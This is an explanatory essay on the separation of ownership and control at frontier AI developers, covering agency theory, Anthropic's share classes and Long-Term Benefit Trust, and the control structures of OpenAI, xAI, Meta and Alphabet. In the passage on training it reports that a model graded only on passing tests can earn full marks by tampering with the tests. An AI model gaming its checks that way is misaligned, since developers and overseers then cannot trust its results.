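# Separation of ownership and control in AI companies: can investors and boards oversee safety decisions they cannot observe?

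## What is the separation of ownership and control, and why is it a problem?

In a large company, the people who supply the money usually don't decide how to spend it. Shareholders have a claim to whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. They elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive and the staff make nearly all the decisions. Lawyers and economists call this arrangement the separation of ownership and control. It lets a business raise far more capital than its managers own. It also puts the owners at risk, because managers may pursue their own interests and the owners may have no way to tell.

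Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, rely on very large amounts of outside money, so they have this problem too. Some of the choices their investors cannot see affect the chance that a model does serious harm. The usual remedies come from a theory that economists developed for ordinary businesses, using examples such as trading companies, railways and managers' spending on office carpets.

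### Other people's money

Adam Smith described the problem in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, first published in 1776. (He probably wrote the passage after that, since the *Editor's Introduction* quotes a 1782 letter in which he promised to add a history of Britain's trading companies.) Investors in a joint-stock company could sell their shares, and they could lose no more than they had put in. In a partnership, each partner was liable for the firm's debts with his whole fortune. Smith wrote that the directors of a joint-stock company managed "other people's money", so nobody could expect them to watch over it as anxiously as partners watched over their own.

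Smith was just as critical of the shareholders. Most of them "seldom pretend to understand anything of the business" and contentedly took whatever dividend the directors thought proper. Limited liability allowed this inattention, and it also attracted people who would never have risked their fortunes in a partnership but would put a fixed sum into a company that gave them no further trouble. Joint-stock companies therefore raised much more capital than partnerships.

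The South Sea Company was one of Smith's bad examples. It had a capital of more than £33 million and an immense number of shareholders. It sent eight whaling voyages to Greenland, made money on one of them, and lost more than £237,000 on the venture. The Hudson's Bay Company, with a capital of no more than about £110,000 and only a few owners, did rather well, and Smith thought so small a group capable of nearly the same vigilance as a partnership. (It also had no competitors, which muddies the comparison.)

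Smith concluded that a joint-stock company could succeed without a monopoly only where its work followed a routine, as in banking, insurance, canals and water supply. Foreign trade needed constant judgement about changing conditions, and he did not believe that directors would supply it. His forecast was poor. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, point out that investors have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return. His distinction between routine work and work that needs judgement has held up better. An outsider can check a manager's work against a rule where one exists, but there are few settled rules for training a new AI model.

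The best-known evidence on who really controlled large companies is in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Means's earlier paper, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), classified the 200 largest American railways, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929 by who had the actual power to choose the board.

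| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Someone using a legal device, such as non-voting stock | 21% | 22% |
| A large minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| A majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| A private owner or group with nearly all the stock | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

Management control meant that no shareholder had a stake large enough to dominate. The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case. Its largest shareholder held 0.34% of the stock, the top twenty together held 2.7%, and none of the twenty was a director or officer. Shareholders could still vote, but in practice a person with a few shares could only stay away or sign a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee chosen by management. Managers therefore more or less picked their own successors. Shareholders could revolt,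 but even John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, had to wage an expensive public campaign in 1929 to remove a chairman who had refused his request to resign.

Legal devices could separate ownership from control even where shareholders were not scattered. The firm Dillon Read controlled Dodge Brothers, a $130 million company, through voting shares that represented an investment of less than $2.25 million. In a voting trust, trustees vote stock they need not own, and Means thought no other device separated control from ownership so completely.

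These numbers are rough, because Means had reasonably reliable information on only just under two-thirds of the companies and described many of his classifications as careful guesses. Historians have also disputed the general picture. Cheffins and Bank (2009) reviewed that dispute in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and found a much more varied pattern in American companies than the standard story allows, though they kept the separation of ownership and control as a sensible reference point. Ma and Shleifer report that in most countries with stock markets, unlike in the United States, large companies have a controlling shareholder, and the main danger is that this shareholder takes value from the smaller ones. So a company can have a powerful owner while most of the people who fund it have no control.

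### Agency costs

Berle and Means worried mostly about self-dealing, where the people in control divert the company's money to themselves, and looked to the law to stop it. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked instead what terms managers and investors will agree on if both know that their interests diverge.

They define an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and hands over some power to decide. Shareholders are principals and managers are their agents. An agency problem exists when the agent has different interests from the principal and knows more about what it is doing. The costs of that problem come in three parts:

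agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to observe and limit the agent. Jensen and Meckling use the word broadly, to include budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspection. Bonding is what the agent spends or gives up to reassure the principal. For example, a manager might promise audited accounts or accept a contract that limits his powers. Residual loss is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

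Their main example is a manager who starts out owning the whole firm. Suppose he spends a dollar of its money on something that pleases him and does nothing for the business. He is a dollar poorer. Now suppose he has sold 90% of the shares and kept 10%. The same dollar costs him ten cents, and the other shareholders bear the remaining ninety. In general, a manager who keeps a fraction α of the shares bears α × $1 of every wasted dollar. (Jensen and Meckling's own figures are a 95% stake and 95 cents.)

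This changes what he chooses. Suppose a perk costs the firm $1 and is worth 30 cents to him. As sole owner, he would turn it down. With a tenth of the shares, he would bear only 10 cents of the cost, so he would accept the perk and gain 20 cents. The other owners would lose 90 cents, leaving a net loss of 70 cents. Jensen and Meckling's examples of such perks include office furnishings, donations to charity and "a larger than optimal computer to play with".

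Luxuries are easier to model, but Jensen and Meckling thought that effort probably mattered more. A manager whose stake has shrunk has less reason to look for new ventures or learn about new technologies, because he does all the work and keeps a small part of the gain. If a month of tedious checking would save the firm $1 million, it is worth $100,000 to a manager with 10% of the shares. He won't do it if he would pay more than that to avoid the tedium.

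When a founder sells shares, he bears the resulting loss in the firm's value himself, because investors anticipate it and pay less. Suppose the firm is worth $100 million while he owns all of it, and investors expect it to be worth $92 million once he keeps only a tenth. They will pay 90% of $92 million, or $82.8 million, for their shares. His remaining shares are worth $9.2 million, so he has $92 million in total and bears the full $8 million loss. Jensen and Meckling prove that an outsider who buys a fraction 1 − α of the firm pays only that fraction of the value he expects it to have after the manager has changed his behaviour.

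The founder therefore has a reason to accept monitoring, and even to offer it. If audits costing $1 million prevented $5 million of waste, the firm would be worth $96 million, and the founder would gain the extra $4 million, minus what the perks he gave up were worth to him. The result is the same whether he or the investors hire the auditor. They use this to explain why managers hire independent auditors voluntarily.

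Harold Demsetz, another economist, took the argument further in *The Structure of Ownership*. He saw a firm's ownership as the outcome of a process in which people maximise value and weigh much more than the risk of shirking, and he thought this made the fears of Berle and Means "meaningless". That seems too strong for AI companies. The argument depends on investors being able to estimate, correctly on average, how a manager in a given position will behave. They can do this without observing the manager, but they need some basis for the estimate. If they have no idea how carefully a developer tests its models, careful and careless developers raise money on the same terms, and the careful one gets no return on what it spent on testing. Jensen and Meckling also assume that outside owners care about the firm only through their own wealth, so harm to strangers matters to them only if it costs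 the company money.

They warn that some residual loss will remain under every workable arrangement. Showing that a remedy falls short of a world in which agents obey at no cost therefore proves little. The useful comparison is with another arrangement that people could actually adopt.

### Why small shareholders leave the watching to others

So far this section has treated the outside investors as one person. When there are thousands of them, each has to decide separately whether monitoring is worth the trouble, and for most it is not.

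Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and would raise the value of a company by $10 million. The shareholders as a group should pay for it. But a shareholder with 0.1% of the shares who paid for it alone would spend $50,000 to gain $10,000. Even the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, with 0.34%, would have gained only $34,000. All shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings, whoever pays, so each does better if someone else pays. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Unless the shareholders find a way to share the cost, the investigation doesn't happen.

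Voting has the same problem. To vote well, a shareholder has to study the question, but one small vote almost never changes the result. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* already described small investors who ignored their proxy forms or signed whatever management sent. *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall* calls them "rationally apathetic". By that reasoning, even a diligent and well-informed investor would do the same, whereas Smith attributed the inattention to comfort and ignorance.

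An investor with a 10% stake, however, would gain $1 million from the $50,000 investigation and would willingly pay for it alone. Shares are also for sale, so a person who thinks the managers are doing badly can buy enough votes to replace them. Ma and Shleifer note that political voters do not have this option. Both remedies work only if the investor can find out what is wrong at a reasonable cost. This was often possible with a badly run railway, since late trains and falling profits are hard to hide.

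### The case for a board

A board of directors partly solves the free-rider problem, because a few people oversee managers on behalf of all the shareholders, none of whom would do it alone. Fama and Jensen (1983) described the board's role more precisely. They studied how large companies, financial mutuals and nonprofits survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences.

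Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps, which are proposing a course of action, approving it, carrying it out and checking how it went. In a small firm one person can do all four, because that person also bears the losses from any mistakes. Where other people's money is at stake, they argue, the organisations that last keep approving and checking separate from proposing and carrying out. If a chief executive wants to build a $10 billion data centre, the board decides whether to go ahead, the executive's staff build it, and the board then compares the outcome with what was promised. The board makes this comparison because the executive, whose reputation now depends on the plan, is a poor judge of whether it has failed.

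This economic case for a board depends on directors having enough information. They can approve only what is proposed to them and check only what they are able to find out, so they may have the formal right to decide but lack the knowledge to use it. They are also agents themselves, with their own reasons to avoid a quarrel. Jensen grew less hopeful about boards, and by 1986, Ma and Shleifer write, he was criticising both boards and incentive pay for serving the managers they were supposed to discipline.

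Investors in a frontier developer might use three remedies from the theory: monitoring, board oversight and incentive pay. Monitoring means that investors, or people they pay, observe what managers do and limit it. Board oversight means that directors approve the major decisions, check the results and dismiss executives who do badly. Incentive pay gives executives shares or bonuses that lose value when the owners lose money, but whether it also rewards caution depends on what the company can measure. Takeovers, lenders and the courts also discipline managers.

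The choice of remedy should depend on what the manager is tempted to do. Even a modest shareholding can deter a manager from wasting company money on perks, since a dollar spent on a perk may be worth only a few cents to him. But if he pockets the dollar he gains all of it, and only an enormous shareholding would deter him, which is why Berle and Means relied on the law. For an AI developer, the remedy should depend on what kinds of decisions affect safety and who makes them.

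### Where the safety decisions fall

Frontier AI models are neural networks. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to input from a user or a program. Developers produce these weights through training rather than writing them by hand.

Training starts with pretraining, in which computers run the network over an enormous collection of text, code and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A large run can occupy a data centre for months. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Each task is set in a training environment, such as a piece of software with a bug to fix and tests that should pass once the bug is gone. Each round of training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns whatever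 the grader rewards, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, for example, a model can earn full marks by tampering with the tests.

Developers also run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and others for deception or disobedience. Staff then use the model for their own work, often as an agent that writes and runs code with little supervision. Finally, the company releases it to customers through an app, through an interface that other programs can use, or by publishing the weights. These stages overlap a good deal. Staff test half-trained versions, and they may use a model for their work well before customers can.

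A safety-relevant decision is a choice in training, testing, securing or releasing a model that changes the chance of serious harm. Staff make a great many of them along the way:

- which data to leave out of pretraining, for instance detailed laboratory methods for handling dangerous viruses
- which training environments to use, and how long to look for flaws in the graders before the run begins
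- when to stop a run, or return to an earlier version, because the model has started to behave strangely
- which evaluations to run, how hard to push the model to reveal a dangerous ability, and which bad results to treat as minor
- which systems the model may reach during internal use, and how much of its activity anyone reviews
- how much to spend on protecting the weights, given that a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards
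- whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

The release is the last of these decisions and the one most like the data centre in the example above, because it has a date, a proposal and a person who has to sign. A board can vote on it, and shareholders will at least hear that it happened. Most of the others are technical choices that researchers and engineers make in their ordinary work, and some hardly feel like decisions at the time. An engineer who finds a flaw in a grader the day before a run is due to start may reasonably think of it as a scheduling question.

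Economists use the term "hidden action" for a choice that the agent knows it has made but the principal cannot observe. Several items on the list fit this description well. A developer that spent a month checking its training environments and one that spent an afternoon may publish similar accounts and sell similar products, and the second will do so sooner. Outsiders see nothing like the late trains that would reveal the difference. The chief executive may not know how thorough the checks were either. Jensen and Meckling note that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, since managers depend on subordinates whom they cannot fully control. News of an engineer's choice may have to pass through a team leader, a head of research and a chief executive, each of whom decides what is worth passing on, before it reaches a director.

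When a release comes before the board, the directors see a summary of test results that depends on which tests the staff chose to run and which failures they judged unimportant. Some harms can also occur without a release. For example, someone may steal the weights, or the model may damage the company's own systems while the staff are using it.

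## Who owns the leading AI developers, and who controls them?

In late 2026, each of the five leading American AI developers had a small group that held control by legal right. Even if all the outside shareholders voted the same way, they would normally lose. This differed from the Pennsylvania Railroad of 1929, which had scattered shareholders and self-perpetuating managers.

| Company | Who controls it | Their share of the company's value | Their power |
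|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | about 9% | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three of seven directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | about 26% (October 2025) | appoints and removes all directors |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | about 42% (before it bought xAI) | about 79% of votes (before it bought xAI) |
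| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 13% (2025) | about 61% of votes (2025) |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | a little over 10% (2025) | just over half of votes (2025) |

The 9% for Anthropic's founders is an estimate based on their reported holdings and the price at which the company sold shares in November. Several of the other figures are at least a year old, and new share sales will have changed them somewhat.

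### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic completed its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $1.9 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. On the same day, the company also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. The offer price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That implies roughly 18 billion shares in total, so although the IPO was one of the largest share sales in history, its buyers got only about 6% of the company.

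Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must file a description of its business, risks and governance with the US securities regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | yes | one per share, but 49.9% of the general vote at most |
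| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | same as Class A | none, unless the law requires one |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | none | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | none | a few specified matters |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't affect the result of any such vote, "regardless of how they vote". Even an investor who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the vote, despite owning most of the company. A dissatisfied outsider therefore cannot buy enough votes to replace the managers.

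According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders decide together how to vote their share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' share, but it disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so no single election could replace all the directors.

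Each founder also holds about 240 million ordinary Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake. Giving these shares away does not reduce a founder's say over Class F, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of them and keep that say.

Existing shareholders had some say in this arrangement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking them to approve it. IPO buyers could read the terms and decline to buy, and demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price the shares above its initial range.

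### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors, is meant to ensure that they do so. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal and choose their own successors.

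This arrangement separates control from ownership more than the voting trusts that Means described, whose trustees voted stock in which somebody had invested money. The Class T share, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, entitles nobody to any profit and so represents no investment.

Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a group of experts in AI and ethics. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth position was vacant. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems a fair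 description of the trustees' careers, though their main job is choosing directors, which requires good judgement about people more than about neural networks.

Anthropic's S-1 explicitly denies the Trust authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The German-language *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions as well as pick directors. It can block a decision in at least one case, which *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes. Anthropic's safety policy requires both the Trust and the board to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that the company's systems add relatively little to dangers that other developers' AI already poses. Otherwise, the chief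 executive and another officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

The Trust also lacked a working majority on the board in October, because one of its four seats was empty. That left three directors it had chosen and three it had not. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by an anonymous writer, loops (2026), reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. Until the trustees filled the empty seat, the management side could therefore win a split vote by voting together.

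Under Nasdaq rules, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Controlled companies can skip some usual requirements, including an independent committee to nominate directors. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by the broadcaster KSL, reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The exemption exists for companies with a dominant owner who can look after shareholders' interests without help. The Trust, however, has no economic stake in Anthropic, and the relaxed rule benefits an executive.

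### How insiders can overrule the Trust, and who can enforce its terms

From the beginning, Anthropic wanted a way to undo the Trust if it went wrong. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but the company did not publish the thresholds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, objected that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. The objection was sound while the trust agreement was secret. The charter contained no override, so loops inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the unpublished agreement.

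Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 in October 2026. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees join them. There is also a narrower check on one of the Trust's four directors. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and the decision then goes to a vote of employees. (This comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which was relaying a report by TechCrunch.)

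Outside investors have no part in the employee vote. One advantage of giving it to staff is that engineers and researchers are the only large group with a vote who can see how carefully the company trains and tests its models. But they also work under the founders and usually hold company stock, so a long delay would cost many of them a lot of money. It is hard to predict how they would vote in a real dispute over safety, and no such vote has taken place yet.

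Sharma found that outside shareholders, alone or as a group, can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power of the relevant shares, excluding the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. They must have held that much continuously for a year and must keep it until the litigation ends. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company each have their own right to enforce the agreement. Shareholders also keep legal remedies that do not depend on the Trust.

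By a rough estimate, ten per cent of Anthropic's voting shares would be worth $100 billion at the offer price, slightly more than the company sold in its entire IPO. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company in non-voting shares, and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up holds about 5% more. Subtracting these holdings from the total of 18 billion shares leaves around 12 billion voting shares, a tenth of which is 1.2 billion. Several large funds could combine their holdings to reach 10%, but investors who first bought in the offering would still have to wait until November 2027.

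Amazon and Google have more money at stake than any other outside shareholder and are better able to understand the technology, but they apparently can't count their holdings towards the threshold because those shares have no votes.

### OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint every director and remove any of them at any time. It also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has raised more money since then, which has probably lowered these percentages without affecting the Foundation's right to choose the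 board.

Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation did, but it could not elect any directors. Instead, it had contracts with OpenAI. Under the terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing.

The Foundation differs from Anthropic's Trust because it has something to lose. For every $100 billion that a delayed model took off the company's value, a 26% holder would lose $26 billion that it could otherwise have spent on its charitable work. That gives it a reason to watch for waste, as an ordinary large shareholder would, and also a reason to dislike expensive caution. Its independence from management was thin at the start, too. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the company they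 were supposed to oversee. (The chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews model releases, was the exception.)

OpenAI filed for its own IPO in June 2026. It filed confidentially, which lets the regulator comment on a draft before the public sees it. The company had not decided on timing, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quotes its explanation that "it may be a while", since some of its plans would be easier to carry out in private. A company must publish its filing before it starts marketing the shares, and Anthropic's example suggests that outsiders learn the most about who can overrule whom when the filing becomes public.

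### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought his AI developer xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. It raised $75 billion, before the banks' option to sell extra shares, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Before the merger, filings with the US communications regulator put Musk's stake in SpaceX at about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, and he kept a secure majority of the votes after the listing. He is also the chief executive, so he can replace the board that supervises him. Anyone who wants to invest in xAI's models must also invest in rockets and satellite internet, and good results in either of those businesses could hide careless AI work for a long time.

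Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is its chairman and chief executive. He controls about 61% of the votes with about 13% of the shares because he holds a class of stock with ten votes per share, while publicly traded shares have one vote each. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed moving to one vote per share. Most of them have supported the change, but it has failed every time because Zuckerberg votes against it.

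Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has three classes of shares, with ten votes, one vote and no votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes. They sit on the board, but neither has been chief executive since 2019. Alphabet is therefore the closest of the five to the arrangement that the theory recommends, in which a large owner watches a hired manager. Both founders are computer scientists with enormous personal fortunes in the company, and they could presumably find out how Google DeepMind tests its models if they wanted to. A pension fund that holds non-voting shares lacks that influence and has to rely on Page and Brin wanting the same things it does.

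### Control with a small stake

*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (2000), by the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis, calls companies like these controlling-minority structures, in which a shareholder controls the company while holding only a small part of the claim on its profits. One way to build such a structure is to issue shares with different voting rights. Another is a pyramid, in which a family owns half of a company that owns half of another company, and so controls the second with a quarter of the money. A third is for companies to hold one another's shares.

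They argue that a controlling-minority structure combines the worst features of dispersed and majority ownership. When ownership is dispersed, managers have little of their own money in the company, but shareholders can vote them out or sell to a raider. A majority owner can't be removed in either way, but bears most of the losses from his own mistakes. The controller in a controlling-minority structure is just as secure and bears very little of the loss.

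They work this out for a controller who has to choose between two projects. The first adds more to the total value of the company. The second gives the controller a larger private benefit, something he does not share with other investors. If he owns a fraction α of the shares, he picks the worse project whenever

loss in total value < ((1 − α) / α) × extra private benefit

A controller with half the shares will accept up to $1 of lost value for each extra dollar of private benefit. At 10% he will accept up to $9, and at 1% up to $99. The loss he will accept grows faster and faster as his stake shrinks. The same incentive affects other choices, such as whether to return spare cash to investors or keep it and run a bigger company.

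With about 9% of the shares, Anthropic's founders as a group would tolerate a loss of nearly $10 for each dollar of benefit to themselves. If they gave away 80% of their shares, they would have less than 2% and would tolerate a loss of over $50. These numbers overstate the danger, since the founders elect only three of the seven directors and the law restricts self-dealing. The danger also depends on what the founders want. Bebchuk and his colleagues had in mind controllers who enrich themselves or build empires. In an AI company, the private benefit may be the prestige of building the most powerful model, or the satisfaction of acting on one's convictions about safety. A founder who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about money can be cautious at the investors' expense, and a small stake makes that easier.

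A small stake gives a controller less financial reason to consider the share price when he makes decisions. That doesn't by itself make him reckless, since his other motives could favor either caution or risk. The trustees have no stake, and so no such financial reason. Outside investors have to guess what the controllers care about, because the evidence they would most like to see, the choices made in training and testing, is hidden from them.

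Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis considered whether reputation might restrain a controller, since investors will pay less next time if he treats them badly. AI developers raise money unusually often, so reputation should be a strong restraint on their controllers. But it only restrains behaviour that investors eventually discover, and they may never discover that an evaluation was rushed.

### The case for keeping investors out

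The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire defended such arrangements in *Principal Costs* (2017). Agency theory concentrates on the harm that managers do when they have control. Goshen and Squire point out that investors do harm too when they have it, and they count both:

control costs = principal costs + agent costs

Managers and investors can both create competence costs and conflict costs. Competence costs come from honest mistakes by people who lack the skill or information to decide well. Conflict costs come from people who serve their own interests or, like small shareholders who don't read their proxy forms, have too little reason to make an effort. Giving investors more power reduces the costs of managers' failings but increases the costs of investors' failings. The best arrangement has the lowest total cost, and it will differ from firm to firm. If outside investors are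 likely to misjudge a founder's unusual plan, they may do better when the founder holds the votes.

Suppose shareholders could vote on each release. If their misunderstandings cost the company $8 billion a year, and the few abuses they prevented would have cost $3 billion, they would be $5 billion a year better off without the vote. On this view, the inattentive shareholders Adam Smith complained about did less harm than they would have done by taking part in decisions.

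This is the best economic justification for what Anthropic has done, and share prices give it some support. Lichtenberg reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, American technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders who keep control may run their companies better. But it may be that only the most promising founders can persuade investors to accept weaker votes, in which case the voting structure doesn't explain the higher returns. Share prices after three years are also a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe.

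The investor ignorance on which the theory relies also complicates it. Investors who cannot judge a safety test would vote on it badly, which is a reason to leave the decision to managers. But they also cannot tell whether managers skipped the test to beat a competitor, so managers' conflicts of interest can do more damage too. Which effect is larger depends on how well-intentioned and competent the managers are. Investors can judge an ordinary founder by a record of products and profits, but no similar record exists yet for avoiding disasters that have not happened. Goshen and Squire's total also counts only costs to investors and managers, so an arrangement could minimise it and still expose everyone else to serious harm.

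The theory allows an investor's competence to change and some investors to know more than others. If the theory is right, the investors who know the most should hold the votes. Anthropic has done nearly the opposite by selling voting shares to the general public and non-voting shares to Google. There are sensible reasons for this, most obviously that Google sells a competing model.

### Investors who also sell the computing power

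Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, before the banks' extra shares diluted them slightly. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) took these figures from the final prospectus and examined Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers. Five of the seven companies that bought non-voting shares in November already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock and offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay the rent on computing capacity. Google had promised up to $20 billion of further financing on certain conditions, and the $10 billion it invested in November counted toward that total. AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and began using its chips, and had paid half.

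These contracts give suppliers powers that their shares don't. The contracts set out when Anthropic may draw on the money, which deliveries release the next payment, and what happens if the rent goes unpaid. Amazon, too, had $15 billion left on a financing facility in July, according to AllMind. A supplier that can slow down deliveries or credit can put pressure on a developer faster than any shareholder vote could. Unlike other investors, it also knows how much computing power the developer is buying and when, though it can't infer from this how carefully anyone is checking the graders.

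Suppliers have their own reasons to want a developer to grow quickly. Say that a three-month delay would spare Anthropic's shareholders an expected loss of $20 billion, but would cost a chip company $2 billion in profit on lost orders. With a stake like Broadcom's recent purchase, well under 0.1% of the company, the chip company would save less than $20 million on its shares, so it would oppose the delay. With a stake as large as Google's it would save nearly $2.7 billion and would be in favour. A supplier's stake therefore has to be large, relative to its sales, before it starts to think like an owner. (Google would have another reason to welcome a delay, since some of the customers would come to it.)

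If the orders are already fixed, the developer bears the cost of a delay because it still has to pay the supplier. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost. If the first year's commitments are spread evenly, three months of them come to about $17 billion, close to the company's third-quarter revenue.

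Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the offering at $131 billion, and the company expected to raise about $117 billion more after fees. For at least the next year or so, it should not have to rush out a model to satisfy an impatient creditor. Its longer-term commitments are more worrying, because it can meet them only with much higher revenue or still more outside funding. A board that agreed to them has already decided how long the company can afford to delay a release, possibly years before anyone knows which model will need the extra time.

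It is unclear how often suppliers use this influence. Zinner cautions that having contractual rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board during the crisis of November 2023, but its offer to hire the staff helped decide the outcome. In a less public disagreement, a supplier could express its views while discussing delivery dates, and the other shareholders would probably never hear of it.

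## Would investors choose more safety if they could see everything?

Better information would help investors stop managers from taking risks that are bad for investors, but it would do much less to prevent risks that are good for investors and bad for other people. Agency theory is about the gap between what managers do and what investors want. What investors want can also differ from what is best for the public, and letting investors watch every training run would not necessarily narrow that second gap.

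In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a company and its investors, such as smoke from a factory. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholars McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as "one giant negative externality", because a company that loses control of a superintelligent model threatens everyone else as well as itself.

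### A delay that investors would reject

Suppose a company's shares are worth $1,000 billion, close to the $965 billion valuation at which Anthropic raised money in May 2026. The company has a new model ready for release. If the model caused a catastrophe, the shares would become worthless and people outside the company would lose $10,000 billion. Delaying the release for more testing would cost the company $5 billion in lost profit and cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, say from 0.3% to 0.2%.

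The extra safety is worth $1 billion to the investors (0.1% of $1,000 billion), but the delay would cost them $5 billion, so they reject it. For society as a whole, including the investors, the extra safety is worth $11 billion (0.1% of $11,000 billion), well above the cost of the delay.

The investors in this example know the probabilities, the possible harm and what every engineer did. A perfectly loyal manager would release the model at once, because the investors want him to.

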